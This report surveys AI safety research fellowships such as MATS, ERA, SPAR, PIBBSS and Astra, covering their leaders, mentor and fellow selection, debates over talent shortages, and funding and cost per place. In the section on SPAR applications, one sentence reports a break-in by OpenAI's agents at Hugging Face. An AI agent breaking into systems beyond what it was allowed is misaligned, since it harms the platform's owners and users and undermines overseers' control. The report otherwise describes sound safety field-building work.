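# AI safety research fellowships and mentorship programs: who runs them, who funds them and where fellows go

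## The programs and the people who founded and run them

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. A research fellowship gives people who are new to the field, or early in it, a few months to work on a project under an experienced researcher, called a mentor. Programs also call these newcomers scholars, mentees or participants, but this section uses "fellow" for all of them. Mentors usually have jobs elsewhere, at an AI company, a university or a nonprofit, so they have little time to spare. For its winter 2022 round, SERI MATS (2022) promised one to two hours of a mentor's time a week. The mentor chose the initial research direction, and the fellow was supposed to find an independent one during the program. Many programs sort applicants into tracks by subject area, such as technical safety,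 governance or biosecurity. Some also offer an extension, which funds selected fellows to continue their projects after the main program.

An hour a week with a mentor is little supervision, so research managers add to it. They are program employees who help fellows plan, finish and communicate their work. In ERA's 2023 round, accepted applicants worked with a research manager before arriving, to refine their proposal and find a suitable mentor, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). Astra fellows have one weekly meeting with their mentor and another with their research manager, according to Constellation's program details. MATS now has more than one rank of research manager. Its advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2026) lists at least three years of management experience as a requirement and leading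 a sub-team of research managers as part of the job. The people who run the programs have different duties. When Kairos advertised for a head of SPAR, the duties were recruiting mentors, keeping them content, and improving the systems for applications, matching, check-ins and project grants. This is field-building, which means bringing people and organizations into a research field rather than doing the research.

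The table gives eight such programs with their leaders as of 2026. "Unconfirmed" marks a detail that no reliable source settles.

| Program | Host | Place | Length | Leaders in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | MATS Research | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months for some | Ryan Kidd (CEO), Christian Smith (COO) |
| ERA | ERA | Cambridge, UK | 8 weeks in 2023 | Jonathan Dannevig (programme director), Nandini Shiralkar (founder) |
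| Pivotal | Pivotal Research | London | 9 weeks | Tilman Räuker (co-director); other co-director unconfirmed |
| SPAR | Kairos | Remote | 3 months | Agustín Covarrubias and Neav Topaz (Kairos); name of SPAR's own lead unconfirmed |
| PIBBSS Fellowship | Principles of Intelligence | London | 3 months | Unconfirmed |
| LASR Labs | Arcadia Impact | London | 13 weeks | Unconfirmed |
| AI Safety Camp | AI Safety Camp | Online | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
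| Astra | Constellation | Berkeley, with a second hub in London | 5 months | Nicole Ross (interim CEO); Connor Smith and Peter Wallich (research programs) |

### MATS

MATS started in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to human survival. The name stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, alignment being the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In its first announcement, that December, SERI MATS described a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. The organizers had asked discussion leaders on a Cambridge reading course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, to name promising participants, and had then interviewed the people named. The only mentor was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Each participant wrote a clearer, expanded version of a piece of alignment research from Hubinger's selection,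 and Hubinger judged the results to decide who went on to two months of original research.

MATS now calls both Kidd and Smith co-founders, but Kidd said in an interview with Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop organized the first round and that he was one of five participants in this pilot. (According to the announcement, ten to fifteen write-ups were expected, one per participant, so the five are probably those who reached the research stage.) Kidd was then working on a physics PhD at the University of Queensland, where he had also run an effective altruism group for several years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of these programs recruited from it early on. During the pilot, Kidd met the organizers in Berkeley and gave them recommendations on how to run the program, and they invited him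 to help with the next round.

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, which opened the second round in April 2022, lists Kidd, Warlop and Z (Zhang) as authors. *SERI MATS Program*, from October 2022, lists Kidd, Warlop and Smith. Smith therefore appears to have joined between April and October, at about the time Zhang left to start the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Warlop stayed to help with one more round. Kidd and Smith can fairly be called co-founders of the organization that exists today, but the title is misleading about 2021, when Kidd was a participant and Smith had not yet joined.

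Kidd and Smith ran MATS as co-executive directors until 2026, when Kidd's title changed, according to his Effective Altruism Forum profile. MATS lists Smith as chief operating officer. Smith studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, did research at CERN and worked in operations at several organizations. He and Kidd also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that several of the programs below use.

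Little of the 2021 format survives. The name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes twelve full weeks in Berkeley or London. Recent extension cohorts alone have had 70 to 80 fellows, according to MATS's job notice *Extension Program Manager*. The staff has grown to match, and its backgrounds are unusually varied. The research managers MATS lists include a former analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, an actuary, two former State Department officials and a number of people with doctorates in fields such as neuroscience and nanotechnology. Kidd told Haimes that many field-building projects began in summer 2022, when funding was easy to get, and few lasted. He attributed MATS's survival partly to routine institutional practices, such as having a human resources department and a policy for protecting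 fellows' wellbeing, but more to a method of choosing mentors that funders trusted. Kidd is the chief executive and is explaining his own success, but applicants can easily ask about the practices he describes.

### ERA and Pivotal

ERA also grew out of a university project, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which started at the University of Cambridge in April 2021. Nandini Shiralkar, then an engineering student there, founded CERI's summer research fellowship. The fellowship left CERI in December 2022. In *Announcing ERA* (nandini, 2022), Shiralkar explained that a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance, would run the fellowship, while CERI would go back to being a student group. One reason for the new name was to avoid confusion, since CERI, SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI all existed at once. A commenter thought it was a mistake to give up the prestige of "Cambridge",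 and Shiralkar replied that the change left room to run programs in other cities.

ERA's early fellows were younger than those at MATS, and their research covered a broader range of subjects. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates. In 2023, 31 fellows spent eight weeks working on subjects ranging from climate tipping points to catastrophic biological risk, and one fellow interviewed by Trinity College, Cambridge was researching American nuclear strategy. ERA narrowed its focus to AI safety and governance in 2024, and has since resumed work on biology only where it overlaps with AI. Sixteen research managers now work across three programs: the main AI fellowship, a residency in frontier AI security called FASR, and a program on AI and biosecurity.

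Trinity called Shiralkar founder-director in 2023, and ERA now lists her as founder. The programme director is Jonathan Dannevig, an engineer and economist with a Harvard MBA who worked at the consultancy BCG, started two companies and was a policy officer at the United Nations. His start date is unconfirmed. Olivia Benoit, who earlier held nearly the same title, has since moved to Constellation. Marcus Norton, a former corporate and environmental lawyer, directs operations.

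Pivotal, in London, draws on some of the same people. Its nine-week fellowship covers technical safety, governance, technical governance (engineering questions raised by AI rules, such as how to verify compliance) and the overlap of AI with biology. *Inside Pivotal*, a spring 2026 notice from BlueDot Impact, lists Tilman Räuker, previously a research manager at ERA, as co-director. BlueDot Impact runs introductory AI safety courses and is the successor to the Cambridge reading course that supplied the first MATS fellows. Pivotal's other co-director is probably Tobias Häberli, but his current title is unconfirmed. The program probably descends from CHERI, in Switzerland, though its earlier name is also unconfirmed.

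### SPAR and Kairos

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, also came out of student circles, but its founders' names are unconfirmed. Kairos, a nonprofit that Agustín Covarrubias and a co-director founded in mid-2024, first supported university AI safety groups and then took over SPAR. The co-director goes by Topaz on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kairos' recruitment notice *Head of Talent Operations* gives the first name Neav, in a line about planning strategy with "Neav and Agus".

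SPAR is remote, so adding a fellow costs little, which has let it grow faster than programs that must house people. In an early advertisement for its third employee, Kairos described SPAR as a three-month program with more than 150 fellows and more than 40 mentors. Kairos (2026) reported that SPAR had grown fivefold since the takeover and was about to admit well over 500 fellows in a single round. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and twelve later that year. Those figures matter more to a prospective fellow than the leaders' biographies, because three people running SPAR and several other projects cannot have given anyone much individual attention. Kairos seems to accept this, and now plans to hire dedicated research managers, chiefly to support less experienced mentors. It has also "recently hired a new lead" for SPAR, but the lead's name is unconfirmed.

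Kairos has also begun supporting generalists, people who run projects, operations or organizations and are not primarily researchers. Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency for this group.

### PIBBSS, LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits trained researchers from other disciplines to work on AI, whereas most of the programs so far teach research to people who already want to work on AI. It built its 2022 fellowship around parallels between natural and artificial intelligence, so it recruited people with graduate-level experience in other subjects. Recent calls for applications have listed neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory.

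Nora Ammann co-founded the program in 2021 and led it until 2024, when she left to join the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. TJ is usually named as the other founder. When Ammann announced the handover, she split her job between two colleagues. Lucas Teixeira, who had joined as a research manager about eight months earlier, took charge of research. Dušan Nešić, who had run operations for about two years, continued to do so. Ammann joined the program's newly formed board.

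The organization has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and kept the old name for the fellowship. For summer 2026, PrincInt offered a three-month fellowship in London, along with two-year postdoctoral posts in Toronto with the Fields Institute, a mathematics research center. Teixeira and Nešić are the last leaders on record, but it is unconfirmed whether they still lead the organization.

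Fellows at LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) work full-time in teams of three or four, and each team writes an academic-style paper under one supervisor. An earlier round ran for twelve weeks from the LISA offices, and a later one ran for thirteen. The program was previously called AI Safety Hub Labs and now belongs to Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit. Its current head is unconfirmed. This matters less to applicants than it would at other programs, because their supervisor and teammates will shape their experience far more than a director will, but donors have more reason to ask who runs it.

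AI Safety Camp is an online, part-time program whose projects are led by volunteers and newcomers as well as established researchers. Its "research leads" do much of what mentors do in other programs. The people most closely associated with the camp are Remmelt Ellen, Linda Linsefors and Robert Kralisch, though it is unconfirmed which of them founded it and who holds which title now. Linsefors reportedly moved to an advisory role before the eleventh edition. At least four research managers at MATS have taken part in the camp, one as a research lead and another as a project research manager.

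### Astra and the company fellowships

Constellation, a nonprofit research center in Berkeley, houses AI safety researchers and runs programs for them, including Astra. Astra is longer than most similar fellowships. The 2026 call, *Astra Fellowship*, offered five months in person, in either an empirical stream or a strategy and governance stream.

Nicole Ross, Constellation's interim chief executive, previously led its convening team, which organizes events and meetings across the field. Before that, Ross worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and at two organizations that direct charitable money, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). *Nate Thomas*, an entry in the business directory The Org, describes him as a co-founder and former chief executive of Constellation. Before Constellation, he co-founded Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and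 led it for two years. Redwood Research's profile, also titled *Nate Thomas*, still lists him as running Constellation, so it is evidently out of date. It is unconfirmed whether Ross took over directly from Thomas, or when.

Fellows will deal more with the research programs team, which Connor Smith and Peter Wallich co-lead. Smith, who has no recorded connection to the Smith at MATS, led engineering teams at software startups. Wallich was a management consultant and then a British civil servant. According to MIT's *Peter Wallich*, he worked on the voluntary commitments that AI companies made ahead of the UK AI Safety Summit and was later a senior risk adviser at the government's AI Security Institute.

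This team also supports the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship. Each company runs its own program in collaboration with Constellation, and the mentors include the company's researchers. Astra's list of mentors includes Joe Benton of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, but Constellation marks all three as taking part through their employer's program. The projects are much like those elsewhere in the field. Sleight, who managed the Anthropic program at Constellation, describes on a personal website supervising more than fifteen projects at once, including work on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them).

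### Staff who move between programs

The programs hire from one another, so the same names keep recurring. Morgan Simpson was a research manager at ERA and a senior research manager at Pivotal, and now leads the design of research management at Constellation. Olivia Benoit directed the ERA Fellowship, then ran Meridian, another Cambridge organization, and now works at Constellation with founders of new safety organizations. Aris Richardson was an ERA fellow in 2023, later worked on programs at MATS, and is now a research program manager at Constellation while finishing a doctorate at RAND. Henry Sleight was an Astra fellow under the Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez, built MATS's London program, and managed the Anthropic fellows. Constellation now lists Sleight's title as "Special Projects". Sleight also co-founded the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops that Kairos has since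 taken over.

Programs sometimes promote former fellows into staff roles. Two of the seven research managers on ERA's main AI fellowship are former ERA fellows, and one of them, Jake Charnock, has also been a MATS fellow. The field is so young that programs have few other places to find people who have managed this kind of research, and fellows benefit from a manager who has been a fellow. The drawback is that a donor who seeks a second opinion on Pivotal from someone at Constellation, or on ERA from someone at Pivotal, may well be asking a former employee of the program in question.

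Constellation publishes long biographies of its current staff, which show who came from ERA, MATS or Pivotal but leave out anyone who left Constellation for those programs. This is much of the reason these careers seem to lead to Berkeley, and usually to Constellation.

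## How program leaders choose research topics, mentors and fellows

### Which problems to support

MATS spreads its places across many research problems because Kidd doubts that anyone knows which will matter. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd compared the program to an index fund. Evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) then made up about 27% of the program, interpretability 26%, oversight and control 18%, research on agency 12%, governance 10% and security 9%.

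These shares depend mostly on how a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organizations rates the people who apply to be mentors. Kidd thinks the committee may have biases, so MATS also takes some mentors for variety. Governance researchers have tended to score low, even though many governance researchers sit on the committee. Kidd says this is because governance research is harder to do well, and because GovAI, RAND and others already had established governance programs. The second reason is more convincing. Experts can judge who is good at an existing kind of work, but their ratings don't show how much of each kind the field needs.

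MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) advertises a job that it likens to grantmaking. The manager considers the committee's ratings alongside evidence from past rounds, such as fellows' ratings of their mentors and what the fellows did next. The manager then proposes how to divide about 300 places a year among mentors and research agendas, and MATS's leaders make the final decision.

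MATS now has seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. They are very unequal in size. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 streams in the empirical track and four in systems security, with some streams appearing under several tracks. (A stream is one or more mentors who share a research agenda.)

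The founding and field-building track is the most unusual of the seven because its fellows don't have to do research. MATS launched it in autumn 2026, along with the biosecurity track. In *Founding and Field-Building*, MATS says it created the track because the field has more promising ideas than people able to run them, and more money than its organizations can use. The mentors are founders and directors. In one stream, fellows would go through thousands of contacts in the database of Halcyon, which invests in safety startups, and match them with the companies it backs. In another, they would run events for Eleos, a nonprofit concerned with the interests of AI systems.

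PIBBSS supports riskier research. According to Kidd, most of the field's money and staff go into one broad plan to build AI systems that are good enough to speed up safety research and safe enough to use for it. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Kidd described PIBBSS as a place for basic research that probably won't succeed but could be critical if that plan fails. He worried that it was moving toward ordinary interpretability work and urged it to "embrace the weird".

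Nora Ammann, who had just stepped down as leader of PIBBSS, replied that the program's first two years had not produced the research she wanted. She had seen many attractive theories come to nothing because nobody found a way to test them. PIBBSS therefore began to look for theoretical work that could be tested by experiment, and to give perhaps 10–15% of places to people doing experimental machine learning. Ammann thought the program would start to lose its character if that share rose above 20%.

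Lucas Teixeira, then in charge of research, criticized both camps. He argued that today's deep learning systems are only stand-ins for the far more capable systems that people worry about, and that researchers who forget this make characteristic mistakes. He also rejected the older habit in AI safety of doing years of philosophy and mathematics before working with a real system. Adam Scholl, a commenter, objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon had hardly depended on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit such people. Teixeira said it would, but better evidence for the bet than that promise is Adam Shai, whom both Kidd and Ammann named as a success. Shai brought in computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of how a system keeps the information it needs to predict what comes next, and now co-leads a stream at MATS.

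ERA emphasizes work that combines engineering and policy. Its round starting in January 2027 has separate tracks for governance, technical governance and technical safety because, ERA says, few people have been trained to work across technical and policy questions. Hardware is a large part of technical governance. One typical problem is how a government could check what another country's AI chips are doing.

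AI Safety Camp's organizers divide project selection by topic. Remmelt Ellen selects projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, and Robert Kralisch selects conceptual and technical ones. MATS would not run a track like Ellen's. Kidd told the Cognitive Revolution that American charity law limits how much advocacy MATS can do, and that fellows and mentors need to trust its political neutrality. MATS does support research on how to communicate about AI risk, which he distinguished from advocacy.

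Astra's strategy and governance stream starts from neglected problems, such as the concentration of power or how to govern a world that already has human-level AI. Constellation wants fellows who can work out what the field is missing and act on it. Its best example is from Astra's first round, when Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how AI might develop.

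### Mentor first or project first

MATS and Pivotal both match fellows with mentors before settling on a project, and MATS fellows mostly work within their mentor's agenda. This suits newcomers, who are rarely good judges of which questions are worth asking, and it makes mentoring easier. But in the PIBBSS post, Kidd called MATS "far from the ideal training ground" for people who might start new lines of research, partly because it picks fellows to suit established mentors rather than for their own ideas. He thought such people needed 12 to 24 months.

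LASR Labs gives more weight to the project than to the supervisor. Fellows spend their first week, "week 0", learning about and criticizing a handful of possible projects. They then state their preferences, and staff sort them into teams. LASR Labs argues that choosing between projects is a research skill, because two equally well-done projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. It also concedes that this skill often takes many years to develop. A week is too short for that, and fellows choose from a list somebody else drew up, but they hear the case against a project before working on it for twelve weeks.

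PIBBSS has to be more flexible, because an applicant from a field such as evolutionary biology may not know what an AI safety project looks like. It told applicants to its winter 2026–27 round in Cape Town that they didn't need a project in mind, since staff would help them find a mentor and develop a project during the interviews. Astra, by contrast, lets people with several years of full-time experience in AI safety work without a mentor, supported by Constellation's staff.

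### Whom to admit

MATS admits people in stages. MATS describes the process for the round that starts in January 2027 as follows:

1. Applicants choose one or more tracks, describe their background, write two answers of about 200–600 words each and name two references. They also take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.
2. Those who pass apply to particular streams and rank them. Applicants to the empirical track must first get through one or two standard assessments of research taste (judgment about which questions and methods are promising) and technical skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours.
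3. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often set interviews or work tests, and rank the people they want. MATS then matches the two sets of rankings.

The later stages vary a lot. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research project and present what they found. Kidd likes this kind of test best because it comes closest to the real work, and a rejected applicant still has a project to show. But it is demanding for people with full-time jobs.

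Kidd advises applicants to finish some research, get a reference from someone the field trusts, and learn the basics. Breadth of knowledge counts for little, mainly because mentors don't ask for it, and Kidd called this a possible weakness. The median fellow is 27, about 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already have a doctorate. These figures partly support MATS's claim that it welcomes talented people whom the usual routes overlook. But Kidd says people who arrive with research experience do much better in the program on average, so "overlooked" probably refers more often to people without the right degree than to people who have never done research.

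Other programs ask for different evidence. LASR Labs uses a skills assessment and an interview. At PIBBSS, people who know the program well read CVs and letters, then ask candidates to write a research proposal as a trial. Astra's application form takes about half an hour, but for the strategy stream Constellation wants applicants who have already engaged with AI safety through a full-time job, an earlier fellowship or a related career. An applicant MATS rejects may therefore suit Astra, and vice versa.

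Kairos reported in September 2026 that SPAR had received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least one for every 12 applications. It attributed part of the interest to news such as the release of Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face.

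That admission rate depends as much on who applies as on whom the program accepts, so it doesn't measure quality. Kairos said that many more of the new applications were weak, and that the number of strong ones had grown more slowly. If none of the 3,600 extra applicants had a realistic chance and the number of places stayed the same, the admission rate would have fallen by 60% without changing a good applicant's chances. Many people also apply to several programs, so adding up applications across the field counts them more than once.

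The acceptance rate also depends on which applicants are counted. Kidd said that MATS had accepted perhaps 4–5% of those who filled in its first form, but closer to 7% of those who then applied to particular streams. SPAR, whose rate may look close to MATS's 7%, is part-time and remote, while MATS is full-time and mostly in person.

Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek's review of three years of writing on the subject. Staff have thousands of applications to read and can give each only a little time, and even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Zurek concluded that programs probably lose promising people more or less at random. She suggested that programs refer strong applicants they narrowly reject to one another, perhaps straight to the interview stage.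 Kairos is piloting a shared database, Talent Commons, that could make this possible. If Zurek is right, applicants have good reason to apply widely and try again. MATS says that it doesn't hold past rejections against applicants and regularly admits people who have applied many times.

### What fellows must produce, and how long they get

LASR Labs has the simplest requirement, which is that each team submit one paper. It reasons that a paper proves to employers that a fellow can do research. A paper shared by three or four people is weaker evidence of each author's ability, but working in a team is closer to most research jobs.

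MATS leaves more to the mentor. Kidd warned that a fellow who finishes without a strong piece of work will often struggle to find a job, even if the program's name looks good on a CV. Fellows in the founding and field-building track may produce an organization, a company or an event. Deger Turan of the forecasting platform Metaculus, a mentor in that track, has no interest in publishing papers himself but will help fellows who want to.

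Longer programs allow more depth but cost more. SPAR's part-time remote projects let people keep a job or stay at university while they find out whether they like the work. Astra keeps people on site for five months because Constellation thinks they learn more among its resident researchers than they would doing the same work elsewhere. Pivotal has also lengthened its program, from nine weeks in earlier rounds to 15 in the round starting in January 2027. MATS ran a ten-week round in autumn 2026 as part of a move to three rounds a year, but about three quarters of its fellows have stayed on for an extension.

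Employers disagree about how long projects should last. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Some complained that three months was too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them look at four or five times as many candidates. Both groups were thinking about hiring, and a short trial that helps an employer fill a vacancy does little for a fellow who needs to learn how to do research.

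### What the field lacks

A dispute about which people are scarce underlies these choices. Kidd's answer comes from interviews that Kidd and colleagues held with 31 senior people in the field for a 2024 report. The report sorts safety researchers into three types. "Connectors" turn theoretical ideas into new lines of experimental work, "iterators" advance existing lines by running experiments, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects so that a team can grow. Most organizations wanted iterators. Groups of about 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, and had trouble finding them because the job requires both research experience and people skills.

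Kidd has since come to favor amplifiers more strongly. He told Haimes that they were the low-hanging fruit of field-building, and 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reported his view that research managers are a substantial bottleneck. He expects amplifiers to become the most wanted type within a year or two, as AI takes over more of the coding. Teichman's interviews support only part of this. Demand for amplifiers was growing, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors, whom almost nobody was hiring in 2024, to become more valuable within two years. A reader who asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked, so both forecasts deserve some caution.

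Teichman says organizations now have money and vacancies but too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire only those who need little supervision. This explains why employers complain of a shortage while able graduates of these programs can't find work. Kidd said that managers at OpenAI may have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one at Anthropic had 18.

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026), Kairos argued that the talent shortage had moved away from research. It estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000–2,500 people that year, while seven programs for other kinds of work would train about 300. Kairos also spoke with about 30 senior leaders, who reported that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies drew hundreds of applications but only zero to five people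 who met the basic requirements.

The fellowship count is fairly reliable, but it measures only how many people the programs train, not how many the field needs. The hiring figures bear directly on scarcity but are much weaker evidence, because they are anecdotes from organizations that Kairos didn't name. Kairos also used the post to announce its Generator Residency. However, its argument is more credible because it was arguing partly against the value of SPAR, its own largest research program.

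Commenters mostly attacked the idea that good generalists must already know AI safety. One, who does similar work at a think tank, thought a capable program manager could learn a new field in two or three weeks. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos replied that it can take months, because a manager in a small organization makes strategic decisions every week and newcomers tend to get the priorities wrong. Both were arguing from experience. Under Zurek's review, another commenter noted that environmental groups such as the Sierra Club have built movements for more than a century, so experienced field-builders clearly exist. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing* (2026), a separate post about the same shortage, was harsher, writing that AI safety organizations can't define what they need and so write bad job descriptions. If that is right, when a vacancy draws hundreds of applicants but no acceptable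 candidate, the problem may lie more with the employer than with the applicants.

Constellation describes a different shortage, of strategic thinking and initiative. It says the organizations in its building look for both, and that even people from established fellowships often don't have enough of either. This is plausible, and Teichman's interviewees said something similar about research taste. But Constellation gives no figures, and it made the claim in an advertisement for the Astra stream meant to teach those qualities. "Initiative" is also so vague that an employer could say almost any disappointing candidate lacks it.

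Zurek's review is the closest to an outside opinion, though Kidd and Topaz both commented on it before publication. Zurek had been in the field for four months, and she warned that much of the review rested on what Kidd and MATS had published. She agreed that generalists are hard to find, but found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, although MATS created its newest track partly to address one. She thought senior operations staff, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff, were particularly scarce. A few months' training won't prepare a recent graduate for those jobs, nor will it produce the senior researchers that Teichman's interviewees lacked. Programs that want to fill either gap will probably have to recruit more people in mid-career, as PIBBSS has done with academics and Astra's strategy stream has begun to do with lawyers, policy staff and people from the AI industry.

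## Who funds the programs and what a place costs

All of the eight programs except AI Safety Camp have taken money from Coefficient Giving. Most of Coefficient Giving's budget comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, partly through their foundation, Good Ventures. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts about $400 million in public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The next largest funder was Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes the money of the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. Many of these figures are rough, but Coefficient Giving also makes grants it doesn't publish, so its lead is probably larger than they show.

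### Grants to each program

The largest grant went to Kairos, which runs SPAR. Kairos announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. Kairos had received $195,000 in general support in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. SPAR will get only part of the new money, because Kairos is also paying for university groups, workshops, an incubator for new organizations and a team for short-notice projects. One commenter welcomed the news but worried that Kairos was taking on too much and overestimating how easily it could tell success from failure in so many areas.

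MATS names its donors and dates their gifts, so its funding is unusually easy to follow. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists Good Ventures separately from Coefficient Giving, whose gifts arrived through two intermediaries. They are in effect one donor, and together they gave about $20 million between May and September 2025. Two grants in June 2024 totaled $3.4 million, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. MATS also lists $450,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a gift from SFF, and free access to OpenAI's products worth about $120,000. OpenAI's contribution is tiny compared with the rest, but the company's models are an obvious subject for fellows' research.

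The British programs have much less funding. ERA's latest grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*, pays for two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance. It is nearly three times the size of an earlier grant of £661,720 that Open Philanthropy recorded. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* lists Pivotal's latest grant, and Open Philanthropy's undated *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* lists the only grant on record for LASR Labs. PIBBSS received $239,000 from Open Philanthropy for an earlier fellowship and about seven times as much for the 2025 one, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*.

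Good Ventures' grant to Constellation, *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*, covers research, workshops and residencies as well as fellowships, so Astra's share is unconfirmed. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support*, also undated, adds $3.2 million.

| Program | Latest public funding from Coefficient Giving | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR (Kairos) | $50 million over two years, for all of Kairos | 2026 | Kairos |
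| MATS | $15.5 million in two payments | July and September 2025 | MATS |
| PIBBSS | $1,686,290 | April 2025 | Good Ventures |
| ERA | £1,876,458 (about $2.3 million) | 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| Pivotal | £686,000 (about $0.87 million) | November 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Astra (Constellation) | $16.75 million, for all of Constellation's programs | June 2024 | Good Ventures |
| LASR Labs | £230,010 (about $0.29 million) | Undated | Open Philanthropy |
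| AI Safety Camp | None | – | – |

Constellation and Pivotal have both run programs since those older dates, so they have presumably had funding that isn't listed on these pages.

### What a place costs

Astra fellows get $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months, according to *Astra Fellowship*. Fellows in the empirical stream also get roughly $15,000 a month for computing, or about $75,000 in total. An empirical fellow costs about $117,000, not counting Constellation's staff and space. A strategy fellow costs well under half that.

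LASR Labs pays each fellow £15,000 (about $19,500 at $1.30 to the pound) for 13 weeks and also covers food, office space and flights. The stipend is a sixth of the Astra figure, but most of the gap comes from computing costs and program length. Per month, LASR Labs pays about $6,500, compared with Astra's $8,400. LASR Labs's budget also excludes some of the cost of a place, because it works from the offices of LISA, which had its own grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*.

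In early 2025, PIBBSS told donors that about $30,000 would pay for one more fellow for three months. That is the cost of adding a fellow to a program that already has staff, so it is much lower than the average cost per fellow. The smallest budget PIBBSS proposed was $1.2 million for a year with ten fellows, or $120,000 each, but this overstates the cost of a place because the budget also covered four full-time technical staff and other activities. The April 2025 grant gives a better estimate because it was for the fellowship alone. If it paid for 20 fellows, the number in PIBBSS's main budget, each place cost about $84,000.

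AI Safety Camp is far cheaper than any of these. Around the start of 2025, Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, offered donors four options:

- $15,000 would support 10 projects, but not a full program.
- $40,000 would pay for the eleventh edition with 25 projects and no stipends.
- $70,000 would add a third organizer and allow 35 projects.
- $300,000 would pay for 40 projects with stipends of $1,500 for each project's leader and $1,000 for each other team member.

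The $40,000 option also relied on $21,000 left over from past camps, so the real cost was $61,000 for 25 projects, or about $2,400 per project. With five people to a project, as in the ninth edition, that is about $490 per person. The version with stipends comes to at most $2,000 per person. The camp has no office, its participants can keep their jobs, and Ellen and Robert Kralisch would have earned $30,500 each for organizing it. By comparison, Kairos now offers junior staff at least $105,000 a year, which is $44,000 more than the full cost of the 25-project camp.

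Astra's figure covers five months of full-time work but excludes staff costs. The figure for the camp's cheapest edition includes them, but that edition gives participants nothing. All the figures leave out most of the value of mentors' time, which their employers largely pay for. For a fair comparison, a donor would need each program's total spending in a year and the number of fellows it took, with extensions counted separately. SPAR's figure will probably rise, because Kairos plans to hire more staff for it and put less effort into keeping computing costs low.

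### AI Safety Camp's funding trouble

AI Safety Camp ran short of money after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some of the camp's grants had come from FTX money, and the organizers set aside $255,000 in case they had to return it. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers in early 2024.

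During that edition, a post titled *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* warned that the organizers could not afford to work unpaid again and would not run a tenth edition without funding. One donor had given €5,000, and five more had offered $7,000 on Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public. Those offers would lapse unless the total on Manifund reached $28,000. AI Safety Camp argued that the program would be hard to restart once its organizers had found other jobs. It also cited a preliminary estimate, from an assessment it had commissioned, that the program produced a new researcher for every $12,000–30,000.

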